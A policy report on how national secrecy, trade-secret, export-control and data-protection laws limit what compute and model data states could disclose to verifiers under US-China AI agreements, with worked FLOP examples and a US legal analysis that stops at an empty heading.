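# How national disclosure law constrains verification data under international AI agreements

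## What an AI agreement would ask states to report

In an international AI agreement, states accept limits or duties on how they and the companies on their territory build and use AI systems. They might agree not to train models above a certain size without safety tests, or to warn one another when a model causes a serious accident. A state that gives something up to keep such a promise will want to know whether the others are keeping it too. Verification means checking whether another party keeps an agreement, through its reports, inspection or technical measurement. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that verification could let China and the United States cooperate on more cross-border risks, because each would have more confidence in the other's conduct.

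Verification usually starts from a declaration, the formal report that a state (the declaring state) makes under the agreement. The declaration gives the verifier, which may be another state or an international body, a definite claim to test. For example, if a state declares that one of its data centres holds 20,000 AI chips, an inspector can count the chips or compare the figure with the site's electricity use.

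Private companies hold most of the facts that would go into such a declaration, and disclosure law protects many of them. Disclosure law means any domestic law that forbids or limits passing information on, whether it binds officials, companies or both. A government can in good faith sign an agreement that requires it to report, then find that its officials would commit an offence by doing so. It can also know this when it signs and use the law as an excuse later. Other states would find it hard to tell the two cases apart, which is a good reason to check the law before settling the text of the duty.

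### Training compute, deployment and data centres

Training is the stage at which a developer runs enormous amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until it performs well. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Proposed rules use it as a stand-in for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model may be. It is a rough stand-in, since better methods get more capability out of the same number of operations. But anyone who knows a few physical facts can work it out:

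training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second of each chip × share of that peak reached in practice × running time in seconds

Twenty thousand chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, perform about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40% of that peak. If an agreement defined a "covered run" as a training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, this run would be covered and the developer's government would have to declare it.

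Deployment is the use of a trained model, whether by customers through an app or by the developer's own staff. It takes compute too, but an operator can spread the work over many smaller sites. The questions about deployment are also different. They concern what the model can do, who has access to it, and what has gone wrong, which can't be worked out from a count of FLOP.

Proposed rules usually target large data centres because the biggest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, closely wired together, for weeks or months. A building that houses them draws as much power as a town and needs a lot of cooling, and only a few firms make the chips. All of this is hard to hide and fairly easy to count, unlike training methods and data, which fit on a disk.

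A count of buildings doesn't show who has to report, because the chips may be in one country and the user in another. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to the Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The operator of such a data centre knows how many chips a customer used and for how long, but may not know what the chips computed. The customer has that information and may be under a different government's jurisdiction.

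### Four kinds of disclosure law

State secrecy law punishes people who pass on information that a government has classified or otherwise treats as secret, usually for national security. Commercial confidentiality law protects trade secrets and other business data that would lose their value in a competitor's hands, and it often binds the officials who receive such data as well as the company's staff. Export control law requires a licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign country or, in some cases, to a foreign person, so sending an email can count as an export. Personal data protection law limits what companies and authorities may do with information about identifiable people, including sending it abroad.

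One fact can fall under several of these restrictions at once. The layout of a data centre that a company runs for a defence ministry could easily be a state secret, a trade secret and controlled technical data. A company that wants to help inspectors can normally consent to the release of its own trade secrets, but it cannot declassify a state secret or grant itself an export licence.

### The three transfers

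A report on private AI activity can be disclosed up to three times, first by the company to its own government, then by the government to the verifier, and then by the verifier to the other members of the agreement or the public. A different law can block each disclosure.

A government might ask a cloud provider which customers ran very large jobs last year. The provider's records may contain the names and contact details of the engineers who opened the accounts. If no statute gives the government a legal basis for the request, data protection law may forbid the provider from handing over those records, even to its own country's authorities.

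Suppose the government has a complete list of the country's AI data centres, and one of them serves the armed forces. Even if the company that runs it reported willingly, an official who copies the entry into a declaration for a foreign verifier may commit a crime under state secrecy law. The fact that the treaty requires the entry is a defence only if domestic law makes it one.

Commercial confidentiality can restrict a verifier from passing data on to other members. Suppose a verifier holds one company's chip numbers as confidential business information, meaning commercial data that a company gives to a government or inspector on condition that it is protected. If a third member suspects cheating and asks for a copy, the verifier may have to refuse, because that member is home to the company's main competitor and the promise of confidentiality was made with that case in mind. Export controls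 can also restrict sharing, since a licence to send a technical description to the verifier may not cover a further transfer to a third country.

Legal permission for one transfer of information does not cover the next. A statute that requires companies to report to a ministry does not by itself allow the ministry to send the reports abroad, and a drafter who has secured the first permission may overlook the need for the second. Inspections also change who needs permission. An inspector who walks through a data centre gets information directly from the company rather than through a government report, so the company's staff must check whether the law lets them show the inspector the room.

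### Where matters stand in December 2026

No AI agreement known to be in force in December 2026 requires states to report compute and let others verify the reports. China and the United States have gone no further than a channel for warnings and a dialogue, and the public details of both include no duty to declare chips or training runs.

On 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in New York, suggesting that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented it as a means of communication and nothing like a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said that export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were outside the talks. China's commerce ministry later said the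 two countries held their first AI dialogue during this round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed within days, and at its end both governments announced that they had agreed to set up the channel and continue the dialogue in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the two announcements match almost word for word, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese State Council kept the ordinary term. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that neither government specified a starting date, the kinds of incident that would justify an alert, or the information that each side would pass to the other. The last omission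 matters most for disclosure law, because nobody can check whether a law forbids a report without knowing what the report would contain.

Trump suggested that the list of what states must report would be short. He told reporters after the summit that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Even a perfectly drafted clause would not overcome a refusal of that kind, because it has nothing to do with law.

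Expectations for the next meeting, on 19 November in Shenzhen, were somewhat higher. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). But two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the incident channel, a separate session of the dialogue or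 data reporting.

The one new AI commitment to come out of Shenzhen is known from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included this commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Compute reports would hardly help with that, since a chip count does not show whether an officer approved a strike.

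Trump's position on regulation is unclear. VOA reported that in Shenzhen he said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* relayed a Fox News report from the same week in which he said that he and Xi both wanted regulations. He may have meant national regulations, which would make the two remarks consistent and leave little room for a foreign verifier.

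Researchers have gone further than the governments. Shih, Song and colleagues, in a paper that appeared on 24 November, sort possible verification methods into those based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They concede that the methods vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research and testing.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). The same article reports that US agencies warned companies that some new Chinese regulations could expose them to asset seizure if they comply with American sanctions or export controls, and that trying to verify their supply chains is also risky. China's commerce ministry replied that the regulations target no particular country and accused Washington of double standards.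 Tracing where chips went is a kind of supply-chain checking, so a company asked to help with a declaration could face conflicting demands under US and Chinese law.

### What companies do not yet have to tell their governments

In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, a commentary that Project Syndicate distributed in October 2026, Lee and Hedlin argue that before either government can send data across the Pacific through the incident channel, it must obtain the data from its leading AI companies. They say those companies do not currently provide what the channel would need.

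Lee and Hedlin find no federal law in the United States that specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. Some states have passed incident-reporting laws, but the federal bills have stalled. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI firms signed in September, commits them to identify and fix safety problems, but it sets no deadlines and does not require them to notify a regulator. The government is also not well equipped to find these problems itself. The Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

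In China, the problem is instead that several ministries and agencies share supervision of AI, and some of them lack technical staff. The government has broad power over technology companies, and its internet regulator has recently required safety testing and protection against loss of control. But many of the most experienced people work at private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's best models or inspect its internal records. Lee and Hedlin propose that the commerce ministry remain responsible for technology-transfer and export rules, so a Chinese report containing technical detail might also need that ministry's approval.

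Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* similarly concludes that without agencies that can evaluate models and define thresholds, endorsement by the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". Lee works at the Asia Society's policy institute, so this support is not quite independent.

Voluntary reporting by companies, where no disclosure law forbids it, may be enough for an occasional alert, but it is a poor basis for a state's declaration. A state that relies on it cannot vouch that its list of covered runs is complete, and when a company leaves one out, the verifier will reasonably suspect the state. A treaty could instead oblige its members to pass the reporting statutes they lack, which is how the Chemical Weapons Convention reached private chemical firms. The present lack of domestic reporting duties is therefore a reason to expect delay, but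 only weak evidence that a compute agreement is impossible.

Lee and Hedlin write about incidents and capabilities, and their argument applies only partly to compute. A government can learn a good deal about chips from export licences, customs records, electricity connections and satellite images, without asking the company that uses them. These sources will not show that a particular cluster was used all spring for one training run of 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The government needs the developer's records or measurements at the site to establish that, and therefore needs a law that entitles it to them.

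## Listing the data and what each item gives away

"Compute" is too vague a term for a lawyer to approve for disclosure. It could mean one national total a year or a record of what every chip did each second, and the same statute may allow disclosure of the total but make it a crime to hand over the record. The drafter therefore needs to list each item exactly, with its precision, frequency and recipient.

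Starting the list from the verifier's questions is better than starting from the data companies already have, because an item that answers none of the questions can be dropped before anyone spends time on its legal status. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reduces verification to four questions: whether the developer did what it declared, whether the declared activity follows the rules, whether anyone has used declared chips for something else, and whether there are large collections of undeclared chips. Good answers to all four rule out a large breach, although Baker and colleagues acknowledge that several small ones could add up, and suggest lower thresholds to allow for this.

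Their paper is a working paper from the research organisation RAND and had not been peer reviewed. Two more proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt AI development well before it produces systems that surpass humans at every mental task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys the available methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete treaty text.

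The inventory below draws on all three. Interconnection is the network that joins the chips, utilisation is the share of their peak speed that the chips reach, and weights are the internal numbers that make up a trained model.

| Item | Question it helps to answer | Who usually holds it | Whose secret it may be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and owners | How much training could the state do, and are any chips missing? | Owner, cloud provider, chip seller | Owner; the state, for government chips |
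| Sites and power | Do the declared data centres exist, and are there others? | Operator, electricity company | Operator; the state, if the site serves defence |
| Interconnection | Could these chips work together on one large run? | Operator, network supplier | Operator and supplier |
| Utilisation logs | When did the chips work, and how hard? | Operator or cloud provider | Operator and its customers |
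| Training compute | Was the run above the threshold? | Developer | Developer |
| Code | Did the run happen as declared, with permitted methods? | Developer | Developer |
| Weights | Is the model under test the one that came out of the run? | Developer, cloud provider | Developer |
| Training data | Did the model learn from prohibited material? | Developer, data suppliers | Developer, suppliers, the people whom the data describe |
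| Evaluation results | Does the model have a dangerous capability? | Developer, outside testers | Developer; the state or the verifier, if the tests are secret |
| Deployment records | Who uses the model, and for what? | Developer, cloud provider, business customers | Users, business customers, developer |

An item of verification data often contains secrets that belong to someone other than its holder. A cloud provider can copy a customer's utilisation log in seconds, but the log shows how that customer trains its models, and the provider may have promised to keep it confidential. The problem is worse for training data, which Scher and colleagues expect to contain personal and health information, classified material, trade secrets, and banking data covered by secrecy laws. The developer can't consent to disclosure on behalf of patients whose health information is in the data.

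With evaluation results, the verifier also has information to protect, because a developer that sees the test questions beforehand can train its model to pass the test. If the test measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, the questions may contain facts that no government wants to share.

Verification data can cover people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues would allow inspectors to interview AI researchers and monitor where they work, which requires a list of names, employers and specialities. Personal data law may restrict that list even where the chip register raises no legal problem.

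### What each proposal asks for

| | Scher and colleagues | Baker and colleagues | Scher and Thiergart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size at which reporting starts | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents; runs above 10²² FLOP | Thousands of high-end chips for several months | No fixed size; perhaps even small data centres |
| Chips and sites | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnection, updated every 90 days | Ownership of large clusters; a register of single chips is optional | Register of chips, owners and locations |
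| Use of chips | Operators' declared workloads; power, heat and network measurements | All large-scale uses, with utilisation data | Register of workloads, in enough detail to repeat a training run |
| Code, data and weights | Code and training data before the run; weights on request | All three | All three, if the verifier repeats parts of the run |
| Evaluations | The verifier's own tests, with a summary for members | Tests on the declared models | Proof that the tests used the right model |
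| Deployment | Declared workloads | Usage data, including prompts and outputs | Records of all use, if the rule concerns deployment |

Baker and colleagues appear to ask for the most data, since their declarations include weights, code, training data and what users typed. But in their design a state reports all this through protective technology, which checks the declaration and releases only a short answer, such as whether the run complied. Under the MIRI treaty, staff of a new technical body examine the code and data themselves, under supervision, at the training site or over a secure link. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve the run in writing before it starts, and they may not carry data or storage devices away.

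A lawyer has to clear inspection by people and checking by machine separately, although the items have the same names. A statute that forbids showing source code to a foreigner may or may not apply to a machine that reads the code and answers yes or no. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors who read the code need no new hardware, whereas most of the less intrusive methods still needed years of development when they wrote. A state whose law forbids access may therefore have no alternative to offer when the agreement starts.

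The lower the reporting threshold, the more organisations need legal advice. A threshold of thousands of chips would cover a few large companies and government bodies. The MIRI threshold is 16 H100s, Nvidia data-centre chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, so it would also cover universities and small firms that have never had to think about state secrets.

The proposals also differ on who receives the reports. Under the MIRI treaty, the technical body must protect commercial and state secrets, but it must also pass everything it receives or generates, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Anyone who clears a Japanese company's chip register for the technical body is therefore also clearing it for both governments. Elsewhere, Scher and colleagues suggest adopting the intelligence services' rule that nobody passes information on without the supplier's permission. That rule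 is sensible but hard to reconcile with unfiltered sharing, and a drafter would have to choose between them.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a much lighter intermediate stage. Once a year, the United States and China would exchange confidential reports on the purpose and capabilities of their most consequential AI systems, the hardware that runs them, and the locations and capacities of data centres. The reports would exclude model weights and algorithms. Each government would also notify the other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Scher and colleagues call the sequence of stages hypothetical and don't recommend it as such, but a government could plausibly clear most of the items on this shorter list for disclosure.

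### A covered run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Suppose an agreement requires states to declare every training run above 10²⁶ FLOP before it starts. (The MIRI treaty would instead ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.) A state has 100,000 chips at one site, and a developer there plans to use them all for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about that of an H100, and utilisation is 40%. These figures are illustrative.

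100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run would pass the threshold on its 29th day, so the state has to declare it. How much does the verifier need to know?

The verifier needs very little data to establish that the run is covered. The state could report ranges of 80,000 to 120,000 chips, 30% to 50% utilisation and 80 to 100 days. These give a total of between about 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The run is covered at either end of that range, so the state need not disclose the exact figures. Even a simple "yes" might be enough, since a state rarely has a reason to falsely declare a covered run.

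Near the threshold, a range doesn't show whether the duty applies. If the developer expected to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range of the same relative width would run from about 0.6 to 1.8 × 10²⁶, which includes the threshold. The agreement could avoid disputes over this by requiring a declaration whenever the top of the range exceeds the threshold.

Showing that there is no second run is much harder. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days (one chip-day is one chip working for one day). The state's chips supply 9 million chip-days in the period. If the declared run used them all, none are left over, but if it used only 6 million, the remaining 3 million would be just enough for a second covered run. The state can therefore report the total number of chip-days it has not accounted for, and the verifier can check whether that total is below a limit. The limit should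 be well below 2.9 million, because a developer that got more speed out of each chip would need fewer chip-days, about 1.2 million at the theoretical peak.

So the verifier needs some of the inputs more exactly than others:

- The number of chips in the declared run can be a range. The state's total number of chips has to be fairly exact, because missing chips could be doing the second run.
- Peak speed follows from the chip type, which is usually public.
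- Utilisation can be a yes or no answer. With 100,000 chips for 90 days, anything above about 13% crosses the threshold, so the developer needn't reveal how well its engineers did.
- The start date has to be exact if inspectors want to be present. The end date can be a range.
- Interconnection can be a yes or no answer to whether the chips can work as one cluster.
- Code, weights, training data and deployment records play no part in deciding whether the run is covered. The verifier might need them to test the declaration, or if the agreement also limits what a model may learn or do.

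Inspectors will need to check the total, so they may still want to see a sample of the logs behind it. The complete logs, however, can stay in the country.

The agreement also has to define what counts as an operation, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. At the same ratio, the developer here would say that a third of its chips' 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations were repeats. The verifier would have to trust the developer about roughly 10²⁶ operations, which is enough to hide another covered run.

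Scher and colleagues define FLOP by the operations performed, which would count repeated operations. This definition is also better for limiting disclosure, because the work the chips did is easier to measure from outside. The work the model strictly required depends on how much data it processed, and the verifier would have to see more of the developer's records to check that amount.

### What a rival could work out from harmless figures

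Anyone who knows a site's electricity use and chip type can estimate how many chips it has, even if the state has disclosed only a range. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 70 megawatts, excluding cooling, would power about 100,000 of them. Scher and colleagues consider electricity use less sensitive than other sources of intelligence, and so easier to share. They are probably right when it is used to find data centres, but it is more sensitive when it can be used to estimate chip counts.

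Frequent power readings reveal more. A model that answers users alternates between heavy computation while it processes a question and lighter computation while it produces the answer, so its power draw can look different from that of a training run. Scher and Thiergart note that earlier attempts to classify computing work from such measurements were effective, but they warn that a state could disguise training by running it perhaps 20% slower. A cheating state would accept that slowdown and an honest developer has no reason to, so a rival may learn more about the honest developer from detailed power data than the verifier learns about the cheating state.

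One proposed remedy is for an inspector to read the code once while recording the power draw of approved work, and afterwards compare only the power draw with that baseline. This makes cheating harder, but anyone who receives the later readings will also learn when the developer has changed what it runs.

In the worked example, monthly readings would be enough to show the developer's schedule. Consumption jumps in March, stays high for three months and falls in June. A competitor that knows how long the developer usually tests a model after training can guess the release date.

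Outage records can help show whether a site is training a model or serving customers. A large training run depends on all its chips working together, so one fault can stop the whole cluster, whereas a site that serves customers will more often lose only part of its load. Maintenance can also stop a whole cluster, so a single stoppage is weak evidence of training, but twenty at irregular intervals suggest that a run was under way and going badly. A hostile state could also use these records to learn how the site copes when its power supply fails.

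National totals can reveal information about individual companies, especially when reported repeatedly. Suppose a larger country reports only how many AI chips it has. If the total rises from 250,000 to 350,000 between two quarterly reports, and newspapers mention one new data centre in that period, anyone can estimate that it holds about 100,000 chips. If the country has only two AI companies, each can subtract its own chips from the total to get the other's.

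A state can lose a military secret in the same way. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to use chip sales records, partly because even classified government programmes probably bought their chips through traceable suppliers. Suppose the records show that 130,000 chips went to the state in the worked example, and companies there declare 100,000. Some of the missing 30,000 will have broken or gone abroad. The number left is a fair estimate of how many the government keeps at military sites that the agreement excludes. They suggest that foreign inspectors could spot-check samples of the sales data instead of seeing the complete records, which would also prevent most of this arithmetic.

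### Why someone has to clear the whole list

Officials can be right that each item is safe to release, yet the items can reveal a secret when combined. For example, the planning authority might confirm that a data centre's address is public, the energy regulator might see no harm in releasing its annual power use, the customs service might clear the chip type, and the company might agree to release the start date. From these four items, a foreign government could work out that a particular developer will begin a run of roughly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP at a known address in a known week. That would be very useful to a spy who wants to steal the weights or to anyone choosing targets for sabotage.

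Baker and colleagues argue that declarations of who owns chips are less sensitive than declarations of how the chips are used, because weights and algorithms are valuable in themselves, unlike a list of data centres. They accept that an enemy could use the list to choose targets, but note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite the same risk. This is a good argument for declaring addresses, but it is weaker when the recipient also gets utilisation figures and start dates, because the recipient can then tell which address matters and when.

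One person or office therefore has to review the complete declaration alongside earlier declarations and whatever the recipient is likely to know already from satellites, company announcements and the press. If the combination reveals too much, the reviewer can make some items less precise, merge them or delay them. Rounding the chip count to the nearest 50,000 barely affects verification in the worked example, because the run is three times the threshold. Merging several sites into one figure means that inspectors who visit one site have no declared figure to check their count against. Delaying a notice until after the run has started defeats its purpose of telling the verifier in advance.

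The reviewer also has to repeat the work with every update. Under a rule like MIRI's, a new chip register goes out every 90 days. The fourth register may reveal a pattern that nobody could see in the first three, and by then the recipient has all of them.

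## Checking United States law

Suppose the covered run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes place in the United States. An American developer rents all 100,000 chips for 90 days from an American cloud provider, and the US government has to declare the run to an international body abroad whose inspectors include Chinese nationals. Congress has passed no statute for this situation, so the lawyer who checks the declaration has to apply laws on spying, exports, email and personal data. The exception in each law needs the closest reading, because it sets out when someone may pass on protected information and who decides.

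### What developers must already report

For almost 15 months the government had a rule that would have covered this run. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 required developers to report training above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the work, who held the weights and how the models performed in safety tests. Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the President direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Lu, *Compute Monitoring*, 2025).

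The Commerce Department had proposed two rules to carry out the order. In January 2024 it proposed that cloud providers report training runs by foreign customers if the resulting model could help with cyberattacks. Each report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses. In September 2024 the department proposed requiring quarterly reports from American developers with runs above 10²⁶ operations and from owners of clusters with a theoretical peak above 10²⁰ operations per second. The developer in the example would have had to report. The cloud provider's 100,000 chips have a combined peak of exactly 10²⁰, so its lawyers could have argued that it was not above the threshold and didn't have to report. Commerce had finished neither rule when Trump revoked the order.

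A reporting duty in a treaty has to last longer than one presidency, so an executive order is a weak foundation for it. The old order's legal basis was also open to doubt. Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that new federal controls on AI need new legislation, because the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides matters of great economic and political importance. Their argument concerns licences to build or release models. Requiring reports is a much smaller use of federal power, and courts might accept it under an existing statute, but a treaty drafter shouldn't count on that.

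Trump's order of 2 June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens by refusing to stifle the industry with "overly burdensome regulation". It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). Developers take part voluntarily, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) notes that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. If the threshold is classified, the government would need a release decision before it could explain to a verifier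 why one model is covered and another is exempt.

Jay Clayton, who leads the administration's new Super Intelligence Force, said in October that it was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group's charter includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Its recommendations are due 120 days after 4 October, at the start of February 2027.

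In Congress, the most relevant bill is the FRONTIER Act, which would apply to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. It would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Lori Trahan, one of its two authors, is rewriting it to expand incident reporting and add disclosure about AI systems that help build their successors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both houses from January, but Trump can veto what they pass. None of the duties these sources describe would require a company to tell the government how many chips it used.

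State law already goes further than federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It covers a developer as soon as it starts a run that it intends to take past that threshold, so the developer in the example is covered from the first day. That developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Developers with revenue above $500 million must send the office summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law firm Sidley's digest of the bill describes a confidential channel for these summaries. Large developers that break the rules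 face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

These reports are exempt from California's public records law. The statute, as published in the legal database Counsel Stack, also lets the Attorney General and the emergency office send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies after "strongly" considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list doesn't include foreign governments or international bodies. California can therefore pass an incident report to the federal government, and federal law determines whether it can be shared further.

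New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for incident reports. The state's public records law lets an agency withhold trade secrets, or business data whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position. A developer in Illinois has to check that state's law separately.

State duties also depend on politics in Washington. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that when Utah considered a bill with a 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed". The bill died in the senate. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred new state incident-reporting obligations, but an outline Trahan released on 19 November would let more protective state laws stand, according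 to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

So the developer in the example would have to tell California if its model escaped control, but would have no general duty to tell the federal government that the run existed. To declare covered runs, the United States would need either a new federal reporting statute or companies willing to volunteer the figures.

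### How far the Constitution lets the government compel reports

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and a demand for a company's records can count as a search. The Supreme Court has long held that people lose most of this protection for information they give to a business, such as the numbers they dial. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Court refused to extend that rule to months of mobile phone location records.

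Lu applies these cases to cloud computing and distinguishes usage from content. Providers need to know how much processing power a customer used, and for how long, to run their business, so the government can probably require them to disclose it. The case for requiring disclosure of the customer's data and code is weaker, particularly if the customer has encrypted them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell "confidential computing", in which the hardware hides data from the provider even while the chips process it, and Lu argues that customers who take such steps can reasonably expect privacy. She adds that a provider with no reason of its own to monitor customers may count as the government's agent if it does so at the government's request, in which case the constitutional limits would apply to it too. An order to build a decryption tool would also face the First Amendment's limits on compelled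 speech.

*Compute Monitoring* is a student's article in a law journal and extrapolates from cases about older technology, so a court could draw the line elsewhere. The line still suits the worked example well, because chip numbers, dates and utilisation fall on the usage side and the verifier needs nothing else to decide whether the run is covered. The January 2024 proposal was riskier because it depended on what a model could do. A provider can't judge that from a bill for chip time, so it might have had to look at what its customer was training.

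Two Supreme Court decisions affect how a statute should compel reports and inspections. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down an ordinance that let police demand hotel guest registers on the spot, because hotels could not have a neutral person review the demand before they faced a penalty. A statute on compute records should therefore let companies object before they face a penalty. Under *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a workplace inspector needs a warrant if the owner refuses entry, although a routine inspection plan can justify the warrant without suspicion of a crime. The Court makes exceptions for a few trades with a history of close regulation, such as firearms dealing and mining, but data centres have no such history.

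The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be such property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to register its pesticides, and the agency wanted to use the data to consider competitors' applications and to publish some of it. For data submitted between 1972 and 1978, the statute guaranteed confidentiality if the company marked the data as trade secrets, and the Court held that breaking this guarantee could be a taking. Monsanto had no such claim for data it submitted after the law changed in 1978, because it then knew what the agency might do with the data. Where there was a taking, Monsanto could seek compensation but couldn't block the disclosure.

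If Congress lets Commerce collect figures on developers' chips under a promise of secrecy and the United States later joins an AI agreement, developers may have a legal claim when the old figures go to the verifier. The simplest precaution is to name the verifier as a possible recipient from the first report onward. That may not be enough, because the Court in *Monsanto* also relied on the company having handed over its data in exchange for a valuable registration. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies report each brand's ingredients for possible publication, even though the companies had fair warning. A compute declaration looks safer than the disclosures in either case, because a range for the number of chips would help a competitor much less than a recipe would, and sharing it with a confidential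 verifier is much less dangerous than publishing it. Source code and weights would be more like a recipe.

### Passing the report to the verifier

#### Classified information

If the government has the figures, they may be classified under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, which binds officials, contractors and anyone else with a security clearance. The order covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, if its release could damage national security and it concerns a listed subject, such as military plans, intelligence, or the weaknesses of important installations. The developer's count of its own chips, kept on its own servers, is not classified, however sensitive it may be, but a count of chips at a military site probably is.

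The order also lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that meets the standard for classification. An entry listing a site's address, power use, chip type and start date together could be classified on this basis.

Three criminal statutes back up the order. Under section 793 of the federal criminal code, a person who wilfully gives national defence information to someone "not entitled to receive it" faces up to ten years in prison. Under section 794, a person who delivers such information to a foreign government, intending or having reason to believe that it would harm the United States or help another country, faces up to life imprisonment or, in some cases, death. Section 783 of title 50 forbids federal employees to give classified information to representatives of foreign governments, also with a penalty of up to ten years in prison.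 It has the clearest exception of the three, for disclosures that the President or the head of the employee's agency has specifically authorised.

The President and agency heads can therefore clear most classified entries in a declaration for release without asking Congress. They can declassify an entry, or keep it classified and release it to a particular foreign recipient under the government's disclosure policy. Nuclear weapons data are the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts them.

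#### Company secrets

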